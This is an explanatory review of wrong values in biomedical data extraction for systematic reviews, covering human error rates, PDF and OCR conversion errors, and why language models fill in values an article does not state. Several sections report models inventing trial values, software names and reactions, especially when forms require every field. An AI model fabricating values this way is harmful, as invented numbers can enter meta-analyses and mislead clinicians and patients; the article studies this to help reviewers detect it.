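# Hallucinated and unverifiable values in language-model extraction from biomedical articles, and auditing by source sentence

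## Data extraction for systematic reviews and the kinds of wrong value

In the data extraction step of a systematic review, someone copies defined items from each included study into a table. A systematic review answers a health question in a structured way, using all the studies that bear on it. The team fixes its methods in a protocol, searches databases, screens the records against set criteria, extracts data from the studies that remain, judges their quality and pools their results. The pooling, called meta-analysis, produces a pooled estimate of, say, how far a drug lowers blood pressure. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, note that a review can often take more than a year and that most clinical guidelines trace back to one.

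Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of the copying. They emerged as a new tool between the 2023 and 2024 updates of *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a running review of automated extraction (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025). Some of the values they enter are invented. Others are real numbers attached to the wrong thing, or come with no information a reader could use to trace them. Human reviewers make the same mistakes, and the research on those is older and in some ways more careful.

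A field is one item from one study, such as the daily dose in the treatment group. The fields in a review of treatments mostly follow PICO (population, intervention, comparison, outcome). Cochrane (2021), the international network that sets much of the standard for systematic reviews, asks for summary data on each group in its checklist. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, these data are a 2×2 table with the number of events and participants in each of two groups, and for a measurement they are a mean and standard deviation per group. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, warn that reviewers often need to calculate or convert the data for a meta-analysis from what the article reports. Extraction therefore involves a fair amount of arithmetic and judgement as well as copying, and Cochrane requires at least two people to extract outcome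 data independently.

An article's abstract seldom contains all the data a systematic review needs. It may give the main result but omit the number of people analysed, the standard errors and most of the harms. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated the extraction for ten published reviews and had to estimate the data from plots for 14 of 52 study reports. Research on automating extraction has nonetheless relied on abstracts, probably because they are short and easy to get. Only 30 of the 117 publications that Schmidt and colleagues collected used full texts.

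To extract data with a language model, a reviewer generally supplies the article and a schema, which lists and defines the fields. The model generates an entry for every field, and the entries form one row of the evidence table. The schema in *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) has 133 columns for prostate cancer trials, and each definition specifies the statistic, population, group, time point and unit. For each column, the system returns either "NR" ("not reported") or a value with a page number, a supporting quotation and a note of whether the evidence is in text, a table or a figure. Returning "NR" is an abstention, meaning that the model leaves the field empty because it found no value.

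### One invented trial, five kinds of error

A hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug randomised 104 people to the drug and 103 to a control treatment, and analysed 100 in each group. The drug group took 5 mg twice daily. At 12 weeks, the mean change in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was −8.0 mmHg in the drug group and −5.0 mmHg in the control group, each with a standard error of 1.2. The article reporting the trial does not mention bleeding.

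| Kind of error | Definition | Example from the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated value | The table has a value where the article states none and implies none | 0 bleeds in each group |
| Misattributed value | The value is in the article but belongs to another group, outcome, time point, unit or statistic | −5.0 mmHg as the change in the drug group |
| Transcription error | The extractor looked in the right place and copied the value wrongly | −0.8 mmHg instead of −8.0 |
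| Omission | The article reports a value and the table lacks it | "Not reported" for the change in pressure |
| Unstated inference | The extractor computed or inferred the value and did not note it | 10 mg as the daily dose |

Neither the zero nor the 10 mg appears in the article, but the 10 mg is correct because it follows from 5 mg twice daily. Its only problem is that a reader who searches the article for "10 mg" will not find it. The zero has no such basis, because an article that doesn't mention bleeding is compatible with no bleeds, with bleeds that nobody recorded, and with bleeds that the investigators recorded but left out. The correct entry for bleeds is "not reported".

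All of these have counterparts in published reviews. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce the data in 201 systematic reviews of harms from the original trials. One meta-analysis recorded zero severe infections in both groups of a trial that did not report that outcome. Such zero assumption errors, as the paper calls them, made up 221 of the 1,762 errors found. Another meta-analysis recorded 482 cases of heart failure in a trial's treatment group. The trial had 68, and 482 was the number of people who stopped treatment because of toxicity. A third swapped the sizes of two groups, 53 and 55. Some reviews also omitted data, such as a meta-analysis of diarrhoea that left out a trial reporting it.

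Their categories only partly match the table above. The 482 counts as a "numerical error", a class that also includes typing slips and miscalculations and accounts for 867 errors, almost half the total. Their count of 33 swapped-group errors therefore understates misattribution as defined here, but we can't tell from the published totals by how much.

The word "hallucination" is looser still. It means output that the source does not support, and the zero bleeds are a clear example. Whether −5.0 for the drug group also counts depends on the definition, because the number appears in the article but the table entry is false. Studies of language models define hallucination differently, so a hallucination rate means little without the study's definition.

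Whether a value can be checked is separate from whether it is correct. If the table correctly gives −8.0 for the drug group but cites no page, quotation or table cell, the value is unverifiable because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, the only way to check it is to read the article again. If the table wrongly gives −5.0 but links to the sentence the value came from, a reader who follows the link will see the mistake. The simplest set-up that Ahuja and colleagues tested, a single pass by one model, scored 89% for accuracy but cited no sources, so all of its values were unverifiable.

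Tables compiled by people also contain values that can't be traced to a source. Xu and colleagues classified 526 of the 1,762 errors they found as "ambiguous", meaning that they could not work out where the number came from and so could not say whether it was right. In one case, a meta-analysis listed nine and 17 people with heart failure in the two groups of a trial whose report gave only a total of 14 cardiac events. The reviewers may have had a reason for these numbers, but they didn't write it down.

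### How a wrong value travels

In the invented trial, the drug lowered pressure by 3.0 mmHg more than the control treatment. Entering −5.0 in the drug field makes the difference zero. If the trial is pooled with four others of equal weight that each found a difference of −3.0, the error moves the estimate from −3.0 to −2.4. This modest shift gets smaller as more trials are added.

Mistakes about precision can do more damage. A common form of meta-analysis weights each trial by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its result. For the invented trial, SE² is 1.2² + 1.2² = 2.88. If someone copies every number correctly from the article but enters each group's standard error of 1.2 in the field for the standard deviation, the trial gets too much weight. The true standard deviation is 1.2 × √100 = 12. The software divides the entered value by √100 to get a standard error, so it calculates 0.12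 for each group instead of 1.2. SE² falls to 0.0288 and the trial's weight rises a hundredfold. If the meta-analysis includes four other trials of the original weight, this one now contributes 100/104, or 96%, of the pooled result.

Estimates for rare events are also sensitive to small errors in the counts. Xu and colleagues give the example of a small trial with two deaths in one group and one in the other, where misreading the two as a one lowers the relative risk from 2 to 1. A false zero tends to pull the result towards "no difference" when the groups are of similar size. However, the classical methods by default drop a trial with no events in either group, so fabricated zeros in both groups have no effect on the estimate.

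The evidence is mixed on how much extraction errors matter in practice. Xu and colleagues re-ran 288 meta-analyses with corrected data. The effect changed by a fifth or more in 37 of them, statistical significance changed in 19, and the direction of the effect flipped in 10. In one, an odds ratio of 3.82 (where 1 means no difference) became 0.93. They had to leave out every meta-analysis with an ambiguous error because there was no correct value to use. Hamilton and colleagues, with a much smaller sample, found that none of ten pooled estimates changed in direction or significance after they resolved the discrepancies they could. They also summarise a 2010 replication of 16 meta-analyses on irritable bowel syndrome, in which extraction errors, together with wrongly included and missed trials, reversed the significance of four. Most errors seem not to affect the conclusion, but a minority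 do, and it is impossible to tell which from the wrong number alone.

Nobody seems to have traced extraction errors beyond the pooled estimate and into guidelines. The closest study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), followed 1,330 retracted trials and identified 68 systematic reviews whose conclusions those trials had distorted. Evidence from the 68 reviews went into 157 guideline documents. A misread number would reach guidelines the same way, but without a retraction notice to alert readers.

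### How often people get it wrong

Tahmasebi and colleagues say that around 15% of extracted items contain an error, and that most errors are minor, such as rounding mistakes. They cite *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), which reviewed six studies of the subject. One of the six compared extractors by experience and found that median rates of inaccurate items ranged from 13.6% to 15.7%, with a further 10.0% to 12.1% of items missing. In total, about a quarter of items were wrong or missing, and the rate was similar for novices and people with more than seven years of practice. The 15% is best read as a rate of wrong values, not counting omissions.

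The 17% figure is the share of trials whose data Xu and colleagues could not reproduce in their audit (1,762 of 10,386). Excluding the ambiguous cases lowers it to 12% (1,236 trials). Each trial normally contributes four numbers (events and participants in two groups), so the rate per number is probably well below 17%. Of the 201 reviews, 171 (85%) had at least one affected meta-analysis, and 167 stated that two people had extracted the data.

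The error rate most open to misreading is "up to 50%", which Ahuja and colleagues, for instance, cite without saying what it is a percentage of. It appears in the abstract of Mathes and colleagues and comes from a 2005 check of Cochrane reviews, which found at least one error in half of the reviews, not errors in half of the extracted values. (Xu and colleagues report the same check as 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%.) Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, mention error rates of up to 77% for outcomes and note that the studies behind such figures define errors differently.

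The usual remedy for extraction errors is to add a second person, but many errors remain. Two randomised trials compared independent extraction by two people with extraction by one person and a check by another. The error rates were 14.5% with two extractors and 17.7% with a checker in one trial, and 15% and 16% in the other. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, had 100 postgraduate students fill in 2×2 tables from 20 trials, then paired most of them to cross-check each other's work. According to the preprint (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), 35% of cells were wrong after single extraction and 22% after the cross-check. The students were reading in a second language, so professional reviewers would probably make fewer errors. Wrong numbers became much rarer after the cross-check, but the share of trials with data matched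 to the wrong group rose from 10.2% to 12.7%. The investigators suspect that the pairs compared the values without asking which group each value belonged to.

All of these rates depend on a reference standard, the values that researchers treat as correct when they score an extraction. It is usually another human extraction, perhaps a more careful one. A mismatch with this standard can have several causes. Hamilton and colleagues' extractors differed from the original reviewers in 27 places, but only three of the differences were mistakes by the original reviewers. Nine were trivial effects of software, seven came from reading plots, seven arose because the review had not specified which of several eligible results to take, and one remained unexplained.

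## Errors that arise when a PDF is turned into text

Software usually has to convert an article's PDF to text before a language model can read it, and the model can only extract what that text contains. A PDF records where each character goes on the page, but often not which characters form a sentence, where a column ends or which table cell a number belongs to. The software has to infer these from the characters' positions. Mortezaagha, Shaw and colleagues (2026) built an extraction system for articles on anticoagulant levels, and warn in *From Chaos to Clarity* that mistakes at this stage carry through to the extracted values.

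Errors in PDF conversion can make extraction less accurate. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long out of date, on ten articles. GPT-4 needed a third-party plug-in to read PDFs and got 68.8% of the data elements right. The plug-in caused most of the errors. When the models were given selected text from the same PDFs, GPT-4 got 100% right and Claude 2 improved from 96.3% to 98.7%. The models also no longer had to search for the right passage, which may explain part of the gain.

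### Reading the embedded text

One way to convert a PDF to text is to read the characters stored in the file. If the PDF came from a typesetting program, the stored characters normally match those on the page, so −8.0 on the page is −8.0 in the text. A scanned page is a picture and may have no stored characters.

The weak point in converting a PDF to text is the reading order. A program that reads straight across a two-column page joins each line in the left column to the line beside it in the right, splicing unrelated sentences together. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversion software, classes this as a critical error, meaning one that can mislead a reader.

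Tables suffer more than running text. Suppose the invented blood-pressure trial also measured the drug group, but not the control group, at week 6. The article prints this table, with each week as a heading over two columns:

| | Week 6, drug | Week 6, control | Week 12, drug | Week 12, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in systolic pressure (mmHg) | −6.1 | | −8.0 | −5.0 |

A human reader knows that −5.0 is the control result at week 12 because it sits under those headings. A simple converter goes through the page line by line, writes out the characters from left to right and throws the positions away. The empty cell has no characters, so it leaves no trace:

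```
Week 6 Week 12
Drug Control Drug Control
Change in systolic pressure (mmHg) −6.1 −8.0 −5.0
```

The text now has headings for four columns but only three numbers. Anyone who matches them from left to right will assign −8.0 to the control group at week 6 and −5.0 to the drug group at week 12. Every digit is still correct, but the second assignment is the misattribution from the earlier example, and here the conversion has caused it before any model has read the article.

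Captions can also be separated from the results they explain. Suppose a bar chart shows how many people "responded" to treatment, and only its caption defines a response as a fall of at least 10 mmHg. The converter keeps the caption but loses the bars, which are graphics, and may place the caption in the middle of a paragraph about side effects. Many systems then split the article into pages or smaller pieces for the model. If the 62% response rate is in one piece and the caption is in the next, the model has a percentage without its threshold. Thresholds in captions are common in the anticoagulant literature, according to Mortezaagha and colleagues. Related details can also be far apart in ordinary text. In *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dose in the methods section that has to be matched to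 an outcome in the results.

### Reading the page image

The alternative is optical character recognition (OCR), which ignores the stored characters and reads a picture of the page. It works the same way on scans and digital files, and it can use the lines and alignment of a table to rebuild the cells. But it has to recognise every character and can get any of them wrong.

Tables usually convert more accurately when a general-purpose model transcribes the page. In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) tested 21 parsers (programs that convert PDFs to text) on 100 synthetic pages containing 451 tables from scientific preprints. A language model scored each result from 0 to 10 on how well it preserved the values, the headings and the links between them, and its scores correlated closely with those of human raters (r = 0.93). Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model asked to transcribe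 each page, averaged 9.55, compared with 5.25 for PyMuPDF4LLM, which reads embedded text, and 2.10 for GROBID, an established parser for scientific papers. Even the Gemini 3 models altered some values and linked some numbers to the wrong headings.

Newer systems score well on average, but a high average can hide serious errors. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which gives a developer's results for its own parser, reports a median score of 0.95 out of 1 on a benchmark of 1,820 tables. The parser reproduced only 485 of the tables (27%) perfectly, and the next-best system reproduced 431. Some of the flaws are probably harmless differences in formatting, but others may not be, and the usual similarity scores are poor at telling them apart. Horn and Keuper's examples of serious errors are 1.12 becoming 112 and −2.8 becoming 2.8, each of which drops a single character.

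### OCR that writes plausible text

Traditional OCR programs recognise characters from their shapes. Many recent systems are vision-language models, which take in an image and generate text one piece at a time. Each piece depends on both the image and the text generated so far, so the model can produce a likely continuation instead of the characters on the page. *PP-OCRv6* (2026), which presents a non-generative OCR system, argues for the older approach on the grounds that its output depends only on the image, while vision-language models tend to "correct" misspellings. Its developers have an interest in the comparison, so independent tests are more useful.

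In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) had 15 systems transcribe pages of ordinary text that contained clearly printed altered words. Some words had their inner letters scrambled, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". The two traditional OCR programs never misread a scrambled word as the original, but 59% of the misreadings by olmOCR-2, a generative model specialised in documents, were the original word. The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but the table they come from covers only the errors. According to the paper's per-word figures, olmOCR-2 misread about 5% of the scrambled words, which would mean that it restored about 3% of them. Gemini 3 Flash, another generative model, restored none, so not all generative models make this error.

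Scrambled words on the page also made one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, misread more of the words that Lee and colleagues had left unchanged, raising its error rate on those words from 0.4% to 2.9%. The word a model substitutes need not closely resemble the printed one. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-OCR read a clearly printed "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

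Systematic reviewers care mostly about numbers, but there is little evidence on whether models rewrite them. Numbers may be safer than words because they have no correct spelling for a model to restore. But some numbers are more likely than others in context, so a model might turn an unusual dose into a common one. The tests of rewriting can't settle this because they alter words. CHAOS-Bench, as *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) describes it, changes one character in two or three words per page. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deliberately leaves numbers and tables unchanged in the pages it alters.

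Models that turn a page into text can change or omit numbers. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 generated pages, each in three versions: clean, digitally degraded, and photographed or re-shared. On a clean page, GLM-OCR misread a total of $426,370 as $420,370, although it copied the same amount correctly where the page gave it in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit page, but read the other two versions correctly. Another model dropped the total from a table in a medical bill. The best model averaged 79.69 out of 100 across the three versions, but that score measures overall similarity, not how often digits are wrong. Most journal PDFs are cleaner than a photographed page, so the risk is probably greatest for old scanned articles.

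Generative systems can also add whole passages. Doulcet and colleagues show an example in which Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a table of percentages that wasn't on the page. An older metric gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as an output without the invented table, while their own metric gave the two outputs 58.7 and 100, respectively. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells the parser that produced the better output. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) also gives an example of GPT-4.1 returning table content that was not in its input. These examples don't show how often this happens in medical articles.

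### Why a matching quotation is not enough

Conversion errors can go undetected when an audit relies on matching quotations. Many systems store a supporting quotation with each value, and a program can check whether the quotation occurs in the article. In practice, the program searches the converted text, which contains the same errors as the text the model read. If OCR has turned a dose of 2.5 mg into 25 mg, the model extracts 25 mg and quotes the sentence containing "25 mg", and the program finds a match. The flattened blood-pressure table has the same problem, because a quotation of the line with −6.1, −8.0 and −5.0 would match even though the line no longer shows which number belongs to which group.

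The pointer should therefore lead back to the page image, with a page number and preferably the coordinates of the passage or cell, so that a reviewer can compare the value with what the journal printed. Whoever converts the PDF has to plan for this beforehand, because plain output in common formats such as Markdown or HTML generally doesn't record which part of the image each element came from, as *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes. Without the coordinates, the reviewer has to search for the passage.

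Coordinates can also be wrong. The ten best systems overall in Doulcet and colleagues' benchmark scored between 70.1 and 88.6 out of 100 on visual grounding, which tests whether they locate content correctly on the page. A page number is a sensible fallback. For PDFs that aren't scans, the embedded text provides another simple check. If the OCR output contains 25 mg where the embedded text has only 2.5 mg, at least one of them is wrong. This check won't catch a correct number placed under the wrong heading.

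### Values that exist only in plots

Some results appear only in a plot, with no sentence or table cell to cite, so reviewers have to estimate them, as Hamilton and colleagues did. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) cites a study in which two raters read values from figures in randomised trials. Their values agreed with the trial authors' source data 66% and 69% of the time when estimated manually, and 75% and 73% of the time with software for measuring plots.

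Models can already extract data from some plots. Polak and Morgan (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, found points with over 90% precision and around 90% recall, with position errors of about 5% or less. These results cover only plots with two axes that their method had identified as extractable. Carstensen tested nine models on 300 synthetic charts and got F1 scores from 79.1% to 96.0%. F1 combines the share of true values that a model found with the share of its reported values that were true. Carstensen's scoring counts a value as correct if it is within 5% of the true value, so 19.0 or 21.0 would pass for a true mean of 20.0. It also ignores which group a value belongs to, so a model that swapped the drug and control groups throughout would get the same score. Carstensen says that accuracy on biomedical figures has not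 been established.

Real charts can be much harder to read. *EpiCurveBench* (Berkane and Majumder, 2026) contains 1,000 published epidemic curves, which plot cases, hospital admissions or deaths over time, with a median of 156 data points per chart. Its score gives no credit for values off by more than 1% of the axis range but allows small shifts in time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 52.3%, while pairs of human annotators agreed with each other at 90.9% on a subset of 100 charts.

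The models in that test are now old. In November 2026, Doulcet and colleagues reported chart scores of 74.1 out of 100 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 92.6 for LlamaIndex's own best parser. The two benchmarks use different charts and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap has closed. The lowest chart score in the 2026 benchmark was 1.2, and several systems in their default settings described a chart without extracting its data. A reviewer who uses a general parser should check that it extracts data from figures.

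A Kaplan–Meier survival curve shows the estimated share of patients who have not yet had an event, such as death, and it steps down when events occur. According to *KM-GPT* (2025), drug companies and research consortia routinely publish these curves but rarely the data on individual patients. Analysts therefore use the curve's coordinates to reconstruct approximate patient data, so they can examine questions the article didn't report on. With an older tool, someone has to click along the curve to get those coordinates.

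*StochIKM* (2026) uses GPT-5 to find the axes, trace the survival curve and locate the drops. The method also uses the table of patients still at risk that accompanies many such plots. However good the model is, the image limits its precision. It can place a drop in time only to within about one column of pixels, and a height only to within about half the thickness of the line. If a plot is 400 pixels high and its line is 4 pixels thick, heights are uncertain by about 2 pixels, or half a percentage point. The first death in a group of 100 patients lowers the curve by one point, which is visible, but in a group of 500 it lowers the curve by 0.2 points, which is less than one pixel.

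Software can get around this limit when the PDF stores the figure as lines with exact coordinates. *RESOLVE-IPD* (2025) reads survival curves directly from these vector graphics. The method doesn't work if the journal embedded the figure as an ordinary image.

A value read from a plot needs at least a link to the figure for auditing, but with only the link, the reader has to measure the plot again. It is better to also save the position of the axes and the points that the person or program read. WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used tool for measuring plots by hand, can save this record, which Carstensen notes makes the extraction reproducible.

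## Why models fill in values that the article does not state

A language model can fabricate a value even when the PDF has converted perfectly. Like the vision-language models that transcribe pages, it writes its answer one piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, often the most probable. Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs*, trained a model to extract results from abstracts of randomised trials. They give the standard formula for the probability of a whole answer:

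```
p(y | C) = p(y1 | C) × p(y2 | C, y1) × ... × p(yT | C, y1, ..., yT-1)
```

The probability of each token in a model's answer depends on the abstract, the earlier tokens in the answer, and what the model learned in training, including how similar trials usually turn out and how articles usually report them.

In the invented blood-pressure trial, the article gives the change in the drug group as −8.0 mmHg. A competent model assigns nearly all the probability to −8.0, whatever other trials found. The article doesn't mention bleeding, but the probabilities for that field still have to add up to 1. If most similar trials reported no bleeds, the model might assign 50% to "0", 20% to "not reported" and the rest to other numbers (these figures are illustrative). Software that picks the most probable answer then enters 0. In the table, this 0 looks just like the −8.0, although it is based on other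 trials. The 0 may be a good prediction of the number of bleeds, but the correct entry is "not reported".

### Why a guess can score better than a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers train and score models rewards guessing. For a model pretrained to predict text from a very large collection, they prove that the error rate in generating statements is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging whether a given statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning roughly that answers given 70% probability are right about 70% of the time,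 so it does not apply to a model that avoids these errors by always answering "I don't know".

The number of bleeds in a trial that doesn't report them is a fact of this kind. But an extractor doesn't need to know it, because the article is enough to show that the correct entry is "not reported". The stages after pretraining therefore matter more here. Developers refine their models and compare them on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

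They propose a different rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 stated in the instructions. A model that is right with probability p can expect this score from answering:

```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
```

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, so answering improves the expected score only above 90% confidence. With t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank.

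| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −8.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

A high threshold for filling in a value suits systematic reviews because a wrong number can enter a meta-analysis unnoticed, while a blank usually just leads someone to recheck the article.

In extraction, unlike in a quiz, "not reported" can be the right answer. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from business documents, gives a correct blank the same credit as a correct value. This reduces the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it, because a wrong value and a blank both count as misses when the document does contain a value. A model would therefore score best by leaving a field blank only when "not reported" is more probable than its best candidate. If it assigns a 40% probability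 to "not reported", 45% to one value and 15% to others, it maximizes its expected score by entering that value, even though the value has a 55% chance of being wrong.

This account is mainly an argument about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues do not train models under different scoring rules to see how much less they guess. The threshold helps only if the model's confidence is accurate, and Kalai and colleagues note that training after the first stage can make calibration worse. If answers given with 95% confidence were right only 70% of the time, a model following the rule for t = 0.9 would give those answers and lose an average of 2 points on each.

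The birthday example involves recalling facts from memory, which an extractor doesn't have to do. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that the earlier framework behind the example had no prompts and counted a statement as a fact if it was in the model's training data. The 2025 version adds prompts, which can include the article, but it doesn't estimate how often models fabricate values when they have the article. Supplying a source doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search for an answer fails.

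### Forms with no room for "not reported"

A model may also fabricate because the form requires an entry. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social-media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form in which every field was required. This table gives the percentage of answers that invented a reaction:

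| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (always refused) |
| Nine smaller open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

The effect of the form was clearest in GPT-5.5. Its prose answers nearly always noted that there were no replies to go by, but it filled in the required form all 40 times. Only the format changed, so uncertainty can't explain the difference. Usman suggests that this happens because developers train models to obey a format strictly and to abstain only as a softer preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict.

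The results don't support the paper's broader claim that the form causes hallucination in all these models. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models invented reactions nearly as often in prose as in the form, so the form can't be the main cause for them. The paper also says that all nine open-weight models ignored the "insufficient evidence" option, but one, Gemma 4 26B, fabricated less often with that option (60% of trials) than in prose (88%). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the test involved no medical articles.

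The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about 20 customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list all 20 times but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A field for the number of bleeds probably carries the same risk as the mood field, since a model can't enter a disclaimer in a numeric field. When the transcript was available, all four OpenAI and Anthropic models filled in every field correctly.

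Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. When the fields were required, an instruction not to infer people's reactions made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tested this way. When fields could be left empty, only GPT-5.5 and Opus used that option reliably.

### Questions that assume an answer, and missing text

Some questions, such as "Which statistical software did the study use?", imply that there is a value to report. In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, Forero and Nieminen (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok to identify the software used in five articles. Two of the articles were narrative reviews that used no statistical software, yet six of the eight answers about them named a program. For one of the reviews, ChatGPT gave "SAS 9.4; R 4.1.2" and Gemini gave "SPSS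 29.0", while DeepSeek and Grok correctly answered "None".

The chatbots may not have had the text of the articles. Forero and Nieminen gave them identifiers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles, but don't say that they supplied the text or that the chatbots opened it. The chatbots' answers about the other three articles suggest that they were working without it. Each of those studies used one program, but only one of the 12 answers named that program alone.

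The answers look more like guesses from what is common in other articles. Gemini answered SPSS for four of the five articles, each time with a version number. SPSS was the most common program in the 1,740 articles that the two researchers later analysed, at 37%. Gemini's only correct answer was GraphPad Prism 8.0 for an animal study. This could also have been a lucky guess, since Prism was the most common program in laboratory research (48%), although the version number was right too.

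The test shows why a reviewer should confirm that the article's text has reached the model. The text of a scanned PDF could fail to reach it if the software reads only embedded text. Five articles are too few to estimate a fabrication rate, and the test doesn't show how these chatbots perform when they have the text. For their main analysis, Forero and Nieminen used a program that searches the full text for a list of software names. It can miss a name or misread its context, but it can't return a name that the article doesn't contain. About 9% of the articles named no software.

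Training can also lead a model to supply values that an article lacks. Schmidt and colleagues, citing Wadhwa and colleagues, report that models fine-tuned on randomised trials filled in typical trial details when given other kinds of study. Wadhwa and colleagues' training data may explain this error. All 1,964 training abstracts described randomised trials and had at least one result to extract, so no training example had an empty correct output. The test set also excluded abstracts with no annotated results, so the problem could not show up in the main scores.

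Models can make such errors without this extra training. In *Zero-Shot Information Extraction for Clinical Meta-Analysis using Large Language Models*, Kartchner, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) gave models instructions but no worked examples. Schmidt and colleagues cite this study as a case in which models made up participant numbers and guessed other trial details. The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, so these cases show that such errors are possible but not how common they are now. The living review lists missing or implied information, numbers and complex descriptions as reported triggers of hallucination. In one project it describes, human annotators also inferred information that the articles lacked, which made the reference standard less consistent.

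### When the article supports two values

Some apparent hallucinations result from a vaguely defined field. Suppose a trial randomised 104 people to a drug and analysed 100 of them, and the extraction schema has a field called "number of participants, drug group". If the model enters 100 and the reference standard has 104, the scorer will record an error, although the article supports both numbers and the field doesn't specify which to enter. Entering 103, the size of the control group, would be a misattribution, and entering 110 would be a fabrication.

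Participant numbers are especially prone to this problem. Schmidt and colleagues note that a number may refer to everyone in the trial, one group, or only the people with a particular outcome. Readers may also have to add up the groups or allow for people who dropped out.

Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory because the question and answer alone don't show which meaning the asker intended. Abstaining with "not reported" would be false, since the article reports both numbers. A better solution is to split the field into "number randomised" and "number analysed", or to have the model return both values with their labels.

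### Hallucination or a difference of interpretation?

Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, argue that most disagreements between models and people in data extraction are differences of interpretation. They took 187 publications and 17 questions from a published review of AI in medical education, and had language models answer each question from the full text. They then compared the answers with those of the original reviewers. Of the 3,179 pairs of answers, 769 (24.2%) disagreed. They sorted these as follows:

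| Disagreement | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers justifiable | 330 | 10% |
| At least one answer incomplete or slightly misclassified | 253 | 8% |
| At least one answer inaccurate | 186 | 6% |

GPT-4o gave 48 inaccurate answers (1.51% of all pairs), and the people gave 139 (4.37%). Long and colleagues found no "factual lapses" by GPT-4o, their term for claims that a publication contains facts it doesn't state. The people did make such claims, for example by listing the United States as one of the countries in a study done only in the UK.

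The distinction between hallucination and interpretation is useful. Two careful readers can disagree about a study's design or its reason for using AI, and counting every such disagreement as a hallucination would exaggerate the problem. But the study gives weaker support to the claim that hallucination is rare, for several reasons:

- The researchers looked for errors only where the model and the people disagreed. If both gave the same wrong answer, it counted as correct, so the true error rates could be higher.
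- They used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare the answers with the publications. Any error it overlooked could have gone uncounted.
- The absence of factual lapses depends partly on how they classified errors. In two cases, the model was wrong about whether a study had used natural language processing (software that analyses text). Their description of these cases includes reporting it for a study that hadn't used it, which could reasonably count as a factual lapse, but they called it a misclassification.
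- The set-up discouraged fabrication. Eight of the 17 questions allowed "N/A" if the study had not applied AI, and the model had to look for quotations before answering. The researchers also refined the questions until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, and they don't mention a separate set of articles for the final test.
- None of the fields asked for a dose, threshold or event count. The questions covered matters such as the title, country, aims and study design.

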